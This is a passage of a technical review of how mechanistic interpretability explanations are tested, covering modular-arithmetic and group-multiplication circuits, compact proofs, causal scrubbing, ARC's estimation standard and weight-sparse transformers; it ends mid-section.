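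The circuits differed considerably. In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, only 21 to 27% of the connections appeared in all three searches on the same group of tokens. But a circuit tested on the data from another of these searches performed almost exactly as well as on its own data. Connections selected for only one group of tokens improved performance on the other groups 81 to 97% as much as on that one. In all but the smallest model, the connections selected for at least three of the five sets of tokens recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy.

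They also swapped the internal activity between sequences of rare and common tokens. In the four larger models, the output followed the swapped activity at least 94% of the time. To check that their methods could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and recall a memorised answer after another. In six of these models, ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different components, and the searches then found circuits that differed in both structure and function.

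This is strong evidence that different circuits can implement the same mechanism, at least for a simple copying task, but it doesn't show that the circuits are fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found using rarer tokens were 92.1% accurate on more common ones, while circuits found using common tokens were only 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to the rare-token circuits being larger. They also didn't test whether the circuits differ in how they handle particular word positions or in the features within a component.

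Mahale considered whether the same explanation could account for his results. If his circuits were interchangeable, they should succeed and fail on the same prompts. He measured this with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance given how often each circuit is right. Kappa was 0.015, so he concluded that the circuits were not interchangeable.

This is weak evidence about mechanisms for the smallest circuits, since circuits that do no better than a coin flip can't be expected to agree. Larger circuits were up to 95% accurate and agreed on as many as 92% of prompts, but kappa stayed below 0.05 because they mostly made their mistakes on different prompts. This fits the earlier finding that IOI circuits reproduce the model's correct answers much better than its errors. The circuits may share a mechanism for the usual cases but differ on the prompts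 where a better explanation would be most useful.

Networks that perform equally well can also differ internally. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) reports on 30 recurrent networks that learned to track, with 100% accuracy, whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones. Interchange interventions on every possible set of units showed that the smallest set carrying the answer had two units in ten networks, three units in nineteen and four units in one. Because these differences are between networks, they don't show that incompatible explanations of a single network can pass the same tests.

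Researchers therefore need tests like those of Makou and colleagues to claim that two circuits are equivalent. These tests run each circuit on the other's data and swap internal activity between the two circuits.

### Several explanations for several purposes

Many philosophers of science think that a system can have more than one legitimate explanation, a view known as explanatory pluralism. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) applies this view to neural networks. It argues that researchers should judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention, and that they may need one division to control a model's outputs and another to detect deception.

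In the two-unit XOR network, the algorithm with "any" and "both" isn't the only one with an IIA of 1. An algorithm that counts the ones in the input and returns 1 if the count is 1 also has an IIA of 1, because $u$ and $v$ together hold the count: both are 0 for no ones, only $u$ is 1 for a single one, and both are 1 for two. The algorithms don't conflict, since knowing the count is equivalent to knowing "any" and "both". *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes more generally that an interpretation depends on the chosen level of detail, so there can't be only one. At the finest level, a circuit is a correct but useless interpretation of itself.

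Pluralism does not apply to explanations that answer the same question at the same level of detail, as rival accounts of small arithmetic networks seemed to do. Méloux and colleagues kept the goal and the kind of simplification fixed for this reason. They accept that someone who only needs to predict or control a network may not care which of the explanations that pass the tests is true. They compare this with classical mechanics, which has two formulations that start from different basic quantities but make the same predictions.

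*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* combines the two views. Researchers are free to choose which questions an explanation should answer, what form it may take and how to measure its errors. After that, which explanations do best is a matter of fact, and there may be several. If several explanations are perfect, asking fewer questions can't narrow them to one, because each still answers the remaining questions perfectly.

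The choice between two explanations matters only if they predict different results for something the user plans to do. "Reverse P" and "copy Q" are equally good for predicting the answer to an XOR problem. But someone who wants to remove Q needs to know which is right, because the network would keep working if it reverses P and fail if it copies Q. Similarly, a developer who wanted to change how GPT-2 small handles names would start in the early layers after reading one of Mahale's two statements and in the late layers after reading the other. Since both statements would answer the same question in the same technical file, the provider couldn't defend them as serving different purposes.

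## What did the dispute over small arithmetic networks show?

Méloux and colleagues found their competing explanations by exhaustive search. In 2023 and 2024, researchers who analysed by hand similarly small networks that do simple arithmetic also reached different explanations, each supported by good evidence. The researchers could run these networks on every possible input, so a lack of data doesn't account for the disagreement.

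### Addition on a clock

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. This is modular addition, the same arithmetic by which a three-hour meeting starting at 10 ends at 1. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It memorised those first and learned to add other pairs only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delayed improvement known as grokking.

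Nanda and colleagues found that the network places the numbers around circles and adds their angles. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30°, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The angles add up to 390°, which is the same as 30°, or 1 o'clock. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, which are 0.5 and −0.87 for 10, and 0 and 1 for 3. Multiplying these gives the cosine and sine of the sum:

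$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta = 0.5 \times 0 - (-0.87) \times 1 = 0.87$$

$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta = -0.87 \times 0 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$$

These are the coordinates of 1 o'clock. The logit for each possible answer is the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum, so it is 1 for 1 o'clock, 0.87 for its neighbours and −1 for 7 o'clock.

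On a single circle of 113 numbers, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998, which leaves almost no margin. The network therefore used five circles, each with the numbers in a different order, and only the right answer scores 1 on all five.

A formula based on the five circles explained 95% of the variation in the network's logits. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the real logits with the formula's, the loss fell, so the unexplained 5% wasn't helping. Removing any one of the five circles from the logits made performance much worse. The explanation also showed, as the outputs did not, that the circuit formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, while performance on new pairs was still poor.

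### The same circles, a different calculation

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of transformer to add numbers modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, and the other always gave both numbers equal weight. Both placed the numbers on circles, but they used different methods to add them. The ordinary transformer added angles, which Zhong and colleagues call the clock algorithm, while the other used what they call the pizza algorithm. Anyone who knew the earlier study might have assumed from the circles that both models added angles.

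The pizza algorithm starts with the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. For 10 and 3 on a 12-hour clock, the midpoint is at (0.25, 0.07), which is at an angle of 15° as seen from the centre. Doubling this angle gives 30°, or 1 o'clock. Any other two hours that add up to 1 on the clock have their midpoint on the same line through the centre, at either 15° or 195°, and doubling either angle gives 30°. The network only has to find which line the midpoint is closest to, much like finding which slice of pizza a piece of pepperoni is on.

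The network can double an angle using absolute values, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$. Two ReLU neurons are enough to compute an absolute value, as in Olah's toy network. The network therefore doesn't need to multiply the two inputs, which a transformer can do with attention but not easily without it.

If $a$ and $b$ are the inputs, $c$ is a possible answer and $w$ is the angle between consecutive numbers, the logits on one circle are

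$$Q_{\text{clock}} = \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

$$Q_{\text{pizza}} = \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It makes the pizza algorithm less confident about some sums than others:

| Sum on a 12-hour clock | Right answer's logit, clock | Right answer's logit, pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 12 + 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 5 + 8 | 1 | 0.71 |
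| 10 + 3 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 10 + 4 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, the two numbers are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre. The same is true of 9 and 3, which have a different sum, so the pizza algorithm can't distinguish the two pairs. A network can avoid this problem by using several circles, because numbers that are opposite on one circle needn't be opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the network with equal attention, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles each, that network was 91.4% accurate and the ordinary transformer was 100% accurate.

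They used two measurements to separate the algorithms. One compares how the output responds to a small change in each input's position. In the clock algorithm, the effect of changing one input depends on the other, because the network multiplies them. The two responses had a similarity of 33% in the ordinary transformer and 99% in the network with equal attention. The 99% similarity rules out the clock algorithm in the second network, but it is weak evidence for the pizza algorithm, since equal attention makes similar responses likely whatever the network computes afterward.

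The other, more specific measurement takes the variation in the right answer's logit among pairs that are the same distance apart and divides it by the variation among all pairs. The result should be low for the pizza algorithm, because distance largely determines the logit there. It was 0.17 for the network with equal attention and 0.85 for the ordinary transformer.

Zhong and colleagues also fitted both formulas to single circles from the network with equal attention. The pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the logits, but the clock formula explained 75%. Someone who tried only the clock formula could have reported a fairly good fit for the wrong algorithm.

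The clock and pizza algorithms don't account for every network either. When Zhong and colleagues let attention depend more on the input, the networks shifted from pizza to clock, and some may have combined the two. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers they trained, and 6 to 12% of those with two to four layers, met their strict standard for arranging the numbers in circles. Others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve, and Zhong and colleagues left those for later work.

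### From addition to shuffling cards

Research on a related task led to a more direct dispute. Modular addition is an example of a group, a set with a rule for combining any two members into a third. One member must change nothing, every member must have one that undoes it, and in a row of three, combining the first two first must give the same result as combining the last two first. The ways of shuffling three cards also form a group, but unlike in addition, the order matters. Swapping the first two cards and then the last two turns A, B, C into B, C, A, while doing the swaps the other way round gives C, A, B.

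Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained small networks to combine two members of a group. Their main example was the group of all 120 shuffles of five cards, known as $S_5$, which has 14,400 ordered pairs. They proposed that the network turns shuffles into matrices, which are square tables of numbers. Mathematicians call such a scheme a representation if multiplying two of the matrices always gives the matrix of the combined shuffle. The algorithm has three steps:

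1. Convert the inputs $a$ and $b$ into matrices $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$.
2. Multiply them to get $\rho(ab)$, the matrix of the combined shuffle.
3. For each possible answer $c$, multiply this by the matrix that undoes $c$, and use the trace of the result (the sum of the numbers on its diagonal) as the logit.

In the simplest representation of card shuffles, the trace is the number of cards that stay in place. Undoing the right answer puts every card back, so the right answer has the highest trace. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is twice the cosine of an angle, so the algorithm of Nanda and colleagues is a special case.

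The evidence was strong. Two representations explained 84.8% of the variation in the main network's logits, and using only the part they explained reduced the loss by 70%. The smaller one records only whether a shuffle amounts to an odd or even number of swaps. Chughtai and colleagues also recovered the matrices for the combined shuffle from the neurons' activity. When they removed the part of that activity that matched the larger representation, the network did worse than random guessing. They found similar patterns in networks trained on six other groups.

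The explanation was weakest on the multiplication in step 2, because it did not describe in detail how a layer of ReLU neurons multiplies. In the neurons for the larger representation, the combined shuffle accounted for only 11% of the variation in activity. The two separate inputs accounted for 77%, and the other 12% matched nothing in the algorithm.

### The same network explained with cosets

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, used the same design and task but reached a different conclusion. Their account relies on subgroups, which are groups within a larger group. With three cards, the two shuffles that leave the last card, C, in place form a subgroup. Combining each of them with the same further shuffle gives a coset, such as the two shuffles that put C first. The cosets of this subgroup sort the six shuffles into three pairs by where C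 ends up.

In this account, neurons rule out possible answers. Suppose a neuron in the five-card network checks whether card 1 ends up in position 5. It receives 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 from the first shuffle, depending on whether that shuffle moves card 1 to position 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. It receives −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 from the second shuffle, depending on whether that shuffle moves the card in position 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 to position 5. The two numbers add up to 0 only when card 1 ends up in position 5, so if the neuron is active, card 1 must be somewhere else. The neuron misses some of these cases because ReLU turns negative sums into 0, but another neuron with the signs reversed can detect them. Combining the evidence for all 25 pairs of card and position identifies the right shuffle.

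Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on the shuffles of five cards ($S_5$) and 100 on the shuffles of six ($S_6$). Almost every neuron received nearly the same value from all the shuffles in a coset. In 126 of the 128 $S_5$ networks, removing the neurons without this pattern left the accuracy unchanged. The researchers also correctly predicted the effects of several changes to the network.

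They found no evidence that the network multiplied matrices, except for the single numbers that record whether a shuffle is odd or even. They also argued that cosets explained most of the earlier evidence equally well. In the matrix explanation, the logit for a possible answer $c$ depends on a trace. In the simplest representation, this trace is the number of cards that stay in place after someone performs the combined shuffle and undoes $c$. These are the cards that the combined shuffle and $c$ put in the same position, so the trace is also the number of these cosets they share. A network that multiplies matrices and one that counts shared cosets could therefore produce identical logits. This is the identifiability problem from the previous section, here with two published explanations.

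### What both accounts left out

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that both earlier groups had described individual neurons correctly but had not worked out how the neurons combine to produce the answer. Chughtai and colleagues had not explained the ReLU step. Stander and colleagues had explained when a neuron's two inputs cancel, but not what values the inputs should have when they don't cancel, and a network with badly chosen values would make mistakes.

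Three cards can illustrate the unified account. If each card is a corner of an equilateral triangle, each shuffle corresponds to a rotation or reflection that moves corners onto corners. A matrix can describe each of these movements, and together the matrices form the representation. The shuffles that move a given corner to the same place form a coset. Wu and colleagues proved that the values a neuron receives from one of its inputs fit their account if and only if those values have both properties that the earlier studies reported.

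For five cards, the corners are five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. Each neuron handles a pair of corners, $b$ and $b'$, and the neurons for all the pairs together give a possible answer $z$ the logit

$$f(z \mid x, y) = -\sum_{b,\,b'} b^\top \rho(x^{-1} z\, y^{-1})\, b' \;\text{ReLU}\big[a^\top (b - b')\big]$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the inputs, $x^{-1}$ and $y^{-1}$ undo them, and $a$ is a fixed direction. If $z$ is the right answer, the shuffle $x^{-1} z\, y^{-1}$ moves nothing. Each term works as a penalty that is largest when the shuffle moves $b'$ onto $b$. With the right answer, this happens only when $b$ and $b'$ are the same corner, and then the ReLU factor is zero. Wrong answers move some corners onto others, so they can incur the largest penalties.

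The account also explained why networks in the 2023 study learned one representation of $S_5$ much more often than another, even though both use 4-by-4 matrices. Wu and colleagues showed that the common one needs 5 corners, and so at least 25 neurons, while the rare one needs 10 corners, and so at least 100 neurons, which is most of the 128 in the main networks.

They then tested how much the earlier interventions had established. They trained networks to add numbers modulo 53 and made the same changes to them. Since 53 is prime, this group has no subgroups apart from the whole group and the number 0 alone, so these networks can't use the coset algorithm. The accuracies nevertheless moved in the same directions:

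| Change to the network | Accuracy, shuffles of five cards | Accuracy, addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the tables that encode the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of both inputs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Reverse the sign of one input | 0% | 0% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with a mean of 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with a mean of −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

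Replacing ReLU with the absolute value also lowered the loss in both cases. Stander and colleagues had considered this a strange result that the matrix account did not predict. Wu and colleagues explain that ReLU of a number is half the number plus half its absolute value, and that in these networks the linear terms cancel out across neurons. The change therefore roughly doubles the logits, which makes an already accurate network more confident.

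The interventions were worth doing because they could have refuted the coset account. But most of them could not distinguish it from other algorithms, and readers can't tell from a list of successful predictions whether a rival account would have made the same ones.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

Wu and colleagues tested their own account with a compact proof, a method that Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) had proposed in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. The idea is that someone who understands a network should be able to guarantee its accuracy without running it on every input. A program called a verifier receives the network's weights and the explanation, and returns a percentage that the accuracy cannot be below. The guarantee has to hold even if the explanation is false, so a bad explanation can only make the guarantee weaker. For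 the card networks, the verifier works as follows:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Find the margin by which it prefers the right answer.
3. Use the differences between the two networks' weights to limit how far the real network's margin could fall below the idealised one.
4. Count the inputs for which the idealised margin is larger than this limit.

For example, if the idealised network gives the right answer a margin of 5 and the real network's margin can be at most 3 lower, the real network must be right. If the real margin could be 6 lower, the proof can't count that input as correct, although the network may well be right.

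The saving comes from step 2. According to the unified account, the margin is the same for every pair of shuffles, so one run of the idealised network replaces 14,400. In principle, a verifier could get the same guarantee by running the real network on every pair, but this takes longer and requires no understanding. A better explanation should therefore give a higher guarantee, a faster proof or both.

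Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on $S_5$. Testing a network on every pair of inputs took 2.20 seconds on average and showed that the networks were essentially perfect. The verifier based on the unified account took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed an average accuracy of 50.4%. This average is misleading, because the guarantee was close to 100% for about half the networks (at least 95% for 45 of them) and 0% for most of the others.

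Wu and colleagues found that many of the networks with poor guarantees did not fit the explanation. In some, the direction $a$ differed between neurons. These networks also had larger weights and a higher loss, so training may have settled on a worse solution. Others had no neurons for some pairs of corners. The 55 networks with neither problem had an average guarantee of 91.7%. This figure may be slightly too high, because the researchers looked for the problems after seeing which proofs had failed, but both problems are definite features of the weights.

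All 100 networks had the properties that the two earlier studies reported, even the 45 whose overall mechanism Wu and colleagues do not claim to understand. The share of such networks was 48% for shuffles of four cards and 78% for $A_5$, the group of shuffles of five cards that amount to an even number of swaps.

A verifier based on cosets alone could guarantee no more than 0% accuracy for any network, because it had to assume the worst case for everything the coset account leaves open. Wu and colleagues don't take this as proof that the account is wrong, because turning an informal explanation into a verifier involves choices, and theirs may have been too pessimistic. A high guarantee is much better evidence for an explanation than a low one is against it. It requires the real weights to be close to those of a network that follows the explanation, so a network that gave the right answers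 by a very different method would not receive a high guarantee.

### Why the proofs stay small

Gross and colleagues had developed the method on an even simpler task. They trained 151 one-layer transformers, with one attention head and no neuron layer, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as it would give the next number down, and copies what it attends to. They wrote 102 versions of the proof, which used this explanation to different degrees. These three show the general pattern:

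| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Number of calculations |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Split the network into three paths and check each exhaustively | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Use more of the explanation | 70.2% | 2 million |

Splitting the network into paths reduced the computation needed for the proof by a factor of about four million and lowered the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. Relying further on the explanation reduced the computation by another factor of about 16 but lowered the guaranteed accuracy by another 25 points. The networks' actual accuracy was the same throughout, so the drop shows how much of the network's behaviour the simplified description did not cover.

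The main obstacle to proofs about larger models is the unexplained part of each component. An ordinary ablation replaces that part with zero or an average, but a proof has to cover the most harmful value it could take. Suppose ten components each add an unexplained amount between −1 and 1. If the amounts are independent, their total will usually be smaller than 4, but the proof must allow for 10. When one component feeds into another, the worst case can grow much faster, until the guarantee falls to zero. Gross and colleagues call this the problem of compounding structureless errors.

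The 0.75 seconds for the card networks doesn't include the time it takes to find the explanation. Wu and colleagues describe the automated search for corners as the most fragile part of the process. They ran it several times for each network and kept the version with the best guarantee. They could not get a useful guarantee about the loss, which depends on the network's confidence as well as on whether its answers are right.

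According to Wu and colleagues, Yip and colleagues found in 2024 that ReLU neurons in networks for modular addition approximate an integral proportional to the pizza formula. Yip and colleagues used this to bound the network's error in linear time, so doubling the size of the problem only doubles the computation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs because they measure accuracy and simplicity together and can test causal explanations regardless of how researchers found them. It also cites a 2025 paper by Jaburi and colleagues that uses the method.

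A proof of accuracy also requires an exact definition of the right answer. Arithmetic provides one, but most text a language model has to continue does not. To apply the method to such a model, researchers would first have to choose a narrower property they could state formally.

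## How can an account of the whole mechanism be tested?

Compact proofs have so far worked only on tiny networks, so researchers testing accounts of larger ones have to accept weaker evidence. One approach is to identify everything that shouldn't matter if the account is right, change all of it at once, and see whether the network still does its task.

### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) turns this idea into an algorithm. The researcher first writes down the steps of the proposed mechanism and which part of the network carries out each step. Any part without a step counts as unimportant. The test then goes as follows:

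1. Pick an input at random and note the value of every step in the proposed mechanism.
2. Start at the output and look at the parts of the network that feed into it. If a part carries out a step, pick another input at random for which that step has the same value. The part's activity must come from that input.
3. If a part is supposedly unimportant, take its activity from any random input. Unimportant parts that feed into the same place share one such input.
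4. Do the same for whatever feeds into the parts from step 2, and continue back to the network's input.
5. Compare the final output with the right answer for the original input, and average over many repetitions.

To test the hypothesis that the network that adds two digits copies the first one, the method replaces each digit's contribution with one taken from a pair in the data. The first digit's contribution can come only from a pair with the same first digit, so it stays the same. The second digit's contribution can come from any pair. Across all 100 pairs, the new second digit equals the old one 1 time in 10, so the network still gives the right sum only 10% of the time. But if the second digit is 0 in every pair the researcher uses, the swap never changes anything and the false hypothesis passes perfectly, because the method can only use the data it receives.

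Making all the swaps at once exposes an error that experiments on single components miss. In the network with two complete adders, removing one at a time suggests that neither matters. Causal scrubbing tests that hypothesis by giving both adders the activity from another input pair. The network then returns that pair's sum, which is right for the original pair only 6.7% of the time.

Redwood Research reports the result as the share of performance recovered:

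$$R = \frac{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{model}}$ is the network's normal loss, $L_{\text{scrubbed}}$ is its loss after the swaps, and $L_{\text{shuffled}}$ is its loss when the right answers are randomly reassigned to the inputs. The score depends heavily on the choice of loss. If the loss is the share of wrong sums, it is 0 for the adding network, 90% after scrubbing and 93.3% after shuffling, so the hypothesis "it copies the first digit" scores 3.5%. If the loss is the squared error, the three losses are 0, 16.5 and 33, and the same hypothesis scores 50%.

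Redwood Research tested the method on a small transformer that decides whether a sequence of parentheses is balanced. The researchers believed that two attention heads checked for equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, and that a third checked whether the nesting depth ever fell below zero. A hypothesis that also described how the first two heads make their check recovered 88%. One that instead described how the third head makes its check recovered 84%, and one that described all three recovered 72%. The score fell because a more detailed hypothesis allows more swaps, and the last one combined activity from up to 51 inputs in a single run.

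The second test concerned induction heads, which copy the name in the "Aunt Sally" example. In a two-layer model, the usual simple account of these heads recovered only 35%. The figure rose to 86% after the researchers allowed for several more routes by which information reaches the head, such as comparing three consecutive tokens instead of one.

It isn't clear how good 86% is. One of the method's authors later wrote, in a comment under the post, that they had been wrong to think they knew how to interpret such numbers. Another commenter, apparently the co-author Buck Shlegeris, called the score the most reasonable measure available but said he regretted having worked on interpretability, because he thought nobody had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a model that wasn't a toy. Redwood Research's results for the IOI circuit were "mediocre", and the group gave up interpretability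 a few months later. A commenter pointed out in reply that the method has worked decently on small models and that the explanation of modular addition held up quite well.

Few others have adopted causal scrubbing. Shlegeris suggests that this is partly because the method is awkward to implement and makes explanations look bad. It can also be slow, since the algorithm follows every path from the output back to the input. Even a mechanism with ten layers of two steps each has 1,024 paths if every step uses the outputs of both steps in the previous layer.

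### Errors that cancel

*Causal Scrubbing* warns that the method won't reject every false hypothesis. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (2023) looked for such cases in small computations with known structure. The method did well in the first experiment, where a program added four digits in a particular order and 24 hypotheses proposed different orders. Hypotheses that misdescribed more of the intermediate sums generally had larger errors.

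The test failed on a program that adds a list of numbers but always returns 2 too much. The last number in each list is either 1 or −1, and the false hypothesis is that the program ignores it. Resampling the last number leaves it unchanged half the time, so the error is still 2. A quarter of the time, 1 becomes −1 and the error falls to 0. In the remaining quarter, −1 becomes 1 and the error rises to 4. The average error is still 2, so the false hypothesis recovers 100% of the performance.

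This can happen only when the program makes mistakes, because a swap can't improve a correct answer. Language models make many mistakes, so the problem is likely to matter in practice. It is easy to detect by comparing the scrubbed output with the program's own output on each input, rather than comparing average errors. In this example, the two outputs differ by 2 in half the cases.

Other failures are harder to fix. A hypothesis may leave out heads that usually suppress wrong answers but only hurt performance on the chosen prompts. Resampling those heads removes the interference, which can offset performance lost elsewhere. The negative heads in the IOI circuit are a possible example. Redwood Research suggested letting an adversary add details to the hypothesis to see whether the score changes, but had not found a general way to do this.

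A vague hypothesis can also pass because it rules out little. "The network returns the sum" is true however the adding network works, and no swap that keeps the sum the same will show which method the network uses. Similarly, the test can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data.

A failed test means that the hypothesis as stated is wrong somewhere, because the swaps are predictions that follow from it. How much the error matters is a separate question. A comment under *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* makes this argument, which seems the right reply to readers who think the method is too strict because a circuit can be real and useful without accounting for everything.

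### Estimating behaviour without sampling it

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) judges explanations by what they let an algorithm do. Anyone can estimate how a network behaves on average by running it on random inputs. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) proposes that an explanation should make it possible to do at least as well, for the same computing cost, by reasoning from the network's structure. If $M(x)$ is the network's output on input $x$, $G$ is the estimate, and $n$ is the number of inputs someone could run in the same time, the condition is roughly

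$$\big(G - \mathbb{E}[M(x)]\big)^2 \le \frac{\mathrm{Var}[M(x)]}{n}$$

The right-hand side is the expected squared error from $n$ random inputs.

Suppose we want to estimate the adding network's average output. An algorithm that uses the fact that the network adds one contribution per digit can average the ten possible contributions of each digit and add the two averages. This gives exactly 9 from 20 numbers, whereas an estimate from 20 random pairs would typically be off by about 0.9. An algorithm based on the explanation "it copies the first digit" would give 4.5, so that explanation fails by this standard.

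The potential benefit is greatest for rare events. ARC gives the example of a catastrophe that happens only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The chance of all three is 1 in $10^{18}$, so nobody could run enough inputs to see it happen. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each probability separately, with about three million runs in total.

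An explanation could pass the test just by including the answer, so ARC's full version requires estimates that are accurate, on average, over many randomly chosen variants of the question. The estimate also has to follow from the structure. If an algorithm runs 100 inputs and gets the same answer every time, it can't extend that answer to other inputs unless the explanation includes a reason they would give the same result.

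ARC doesn't require people to understand the explanation, so it could be as large as the network and just as unreadable. An explanation that meets this standard could help an auditor calculate a risk even if nobody understands how the network works. It is still a conjecture that every network has a suitable explanation. By late 2025, ARC had methods for several problems with random weights and had made partial progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer was trained.

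### The smallest networks nobody fully understands

ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) shows how demanding the standard is. It is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The networks for that task read the list one number at a time. ARC describes its work on three of them:

| Parameters | Length of list | Accuracy | State of the explanation |
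|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | over 99.99% | fully understood |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | more or less fully understood |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | incomplete |

ARC calculated from the smallest network's weights that the network should make a mistake on about one in 13,000 lists, very close to the measured rate. Estimating the rate as precisely by sampling would take tens of thousands of lists.

ARC also has a stricter test of whether an explanation is complete, called surprise accounting. It measures, in bits, how much luck the explanation leaves unaccounted for. For instance, checking whether a weight is positive or negative adds one bit, because it could have been either. An explanation is complete if its total is no larger than the number of bits of selection that training applied to the network. The total for the smallest network was about 40 bits, over half of which came from two pairs of values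 that had to be nearly equal. Lookup tables get high totals because the number of cases to check grows much faster than the number of weights.

ARC found simple formulas that approximately describe five of the 16 neurons in the 432-parameter network. One neuron keeps track of the largest number so far, leaving out the most recent one. Others compare the most recent number with the largest of a particular subset. These formulas suggested a way to do the task, and ARC used it to build a 22-neuron network by hand that was 99% accurate. But most of the trained network's neurons didn't correspond to neurons in the hand-built one, and the small errors in the formulas built up, so ARC still couldn't explain why the trained network was right 95.3% of the time.

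When ARC published the collection, it said that estimating this network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does would be a major research breakthrough. This standard is strict, and a less complete account of the network might be enough for many purposes. But ARC's comparison with larger models is fair, because language models can easily do these tasks and a full account of a language model would have to explain how it does them.

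### Networks with a known mechanism

Researchers running these tests usually don't know the right explanation in advance. To test whether a method can recover a mechanism, they need networks whose mechanism they already know. Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, so researchers can check an explanation against the program. These networks are easy to make, but their weights look little like those of trained networks. InterpBench is a collection of small transformers trained to implement known circuits, which makes their weights more realistic.

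*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* could show that the substitute model skipped a step only because the original network's mechanism was already known. Even when the mechanism is known, the choice of ablation can change which connections belong in the circuit. Results on these networks also don't necessarily carry over to ordinary ones. Gemini, for example, performed much worse on Llama-3-8B.

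*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* tests six circuits, some artificial and some published, for three properties: whether they preserve the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to them, and whether they contain anything unnecessary. The docstring circuit passed the test for unnecessary parts. Two of the circuits could lose 20% of their connections with little effect on how well they matched the model. Such a circuit may still be accurate, but an explanation that gives every connection a role probably includes some that do nothing important.

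### Training models to be easier to explain

Another possibility is to train a network whose mechanism is easier to isolate. In the OpenAI study *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections. For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do the task when the activity of everything outside the circuit was replaced with its average.

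The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. The simplest one determines whether a string of text in the code should end with a single or a double quotation mark. It has 12 nodes (such as neurons) and 9 connections. One neuron detects that a quotation mark has occurred and another registers which kind. Near the end of the model, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and the second to copy its type. Removing only the circuits badly damaged performance on their tasks, so they were necessary as well as sufficient.

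Gao and colleagues also used a circuit to predict mistakes, which is better evidence. When the model has to close a list in Python, it must write one bracket for a simple list and two for a list inside a list. The circuit estimates the depth by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 40 give only 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from one open bracket among 10. They therefore predicted that the model would mistake a long nested list for a simple one. The model made this mistake even with nothing ablated, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Adding unmatched brackets in a comment before a simple list caused the opposite mistake.

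These sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability. A researcher took about a day to interpret each of the three circuits studied closely, and the team had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The team also tried training a sparse model together with an ordinary one and translating between the two. Changing the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark also changed the ordinary model's answer. The researchers call this work preliminary, and it raises the usual question of whether an explanation of a substitute model holds for the original.

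Even the quotation-mark circuit isn't completely separate from the rest of the model. Its main components have 41 connections, and the explanation uses only 9. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) addresses this by trying to explain single weights. It finds explanations for a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models, but not in ordinary ones.

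### Small circuits that the model doesn't use

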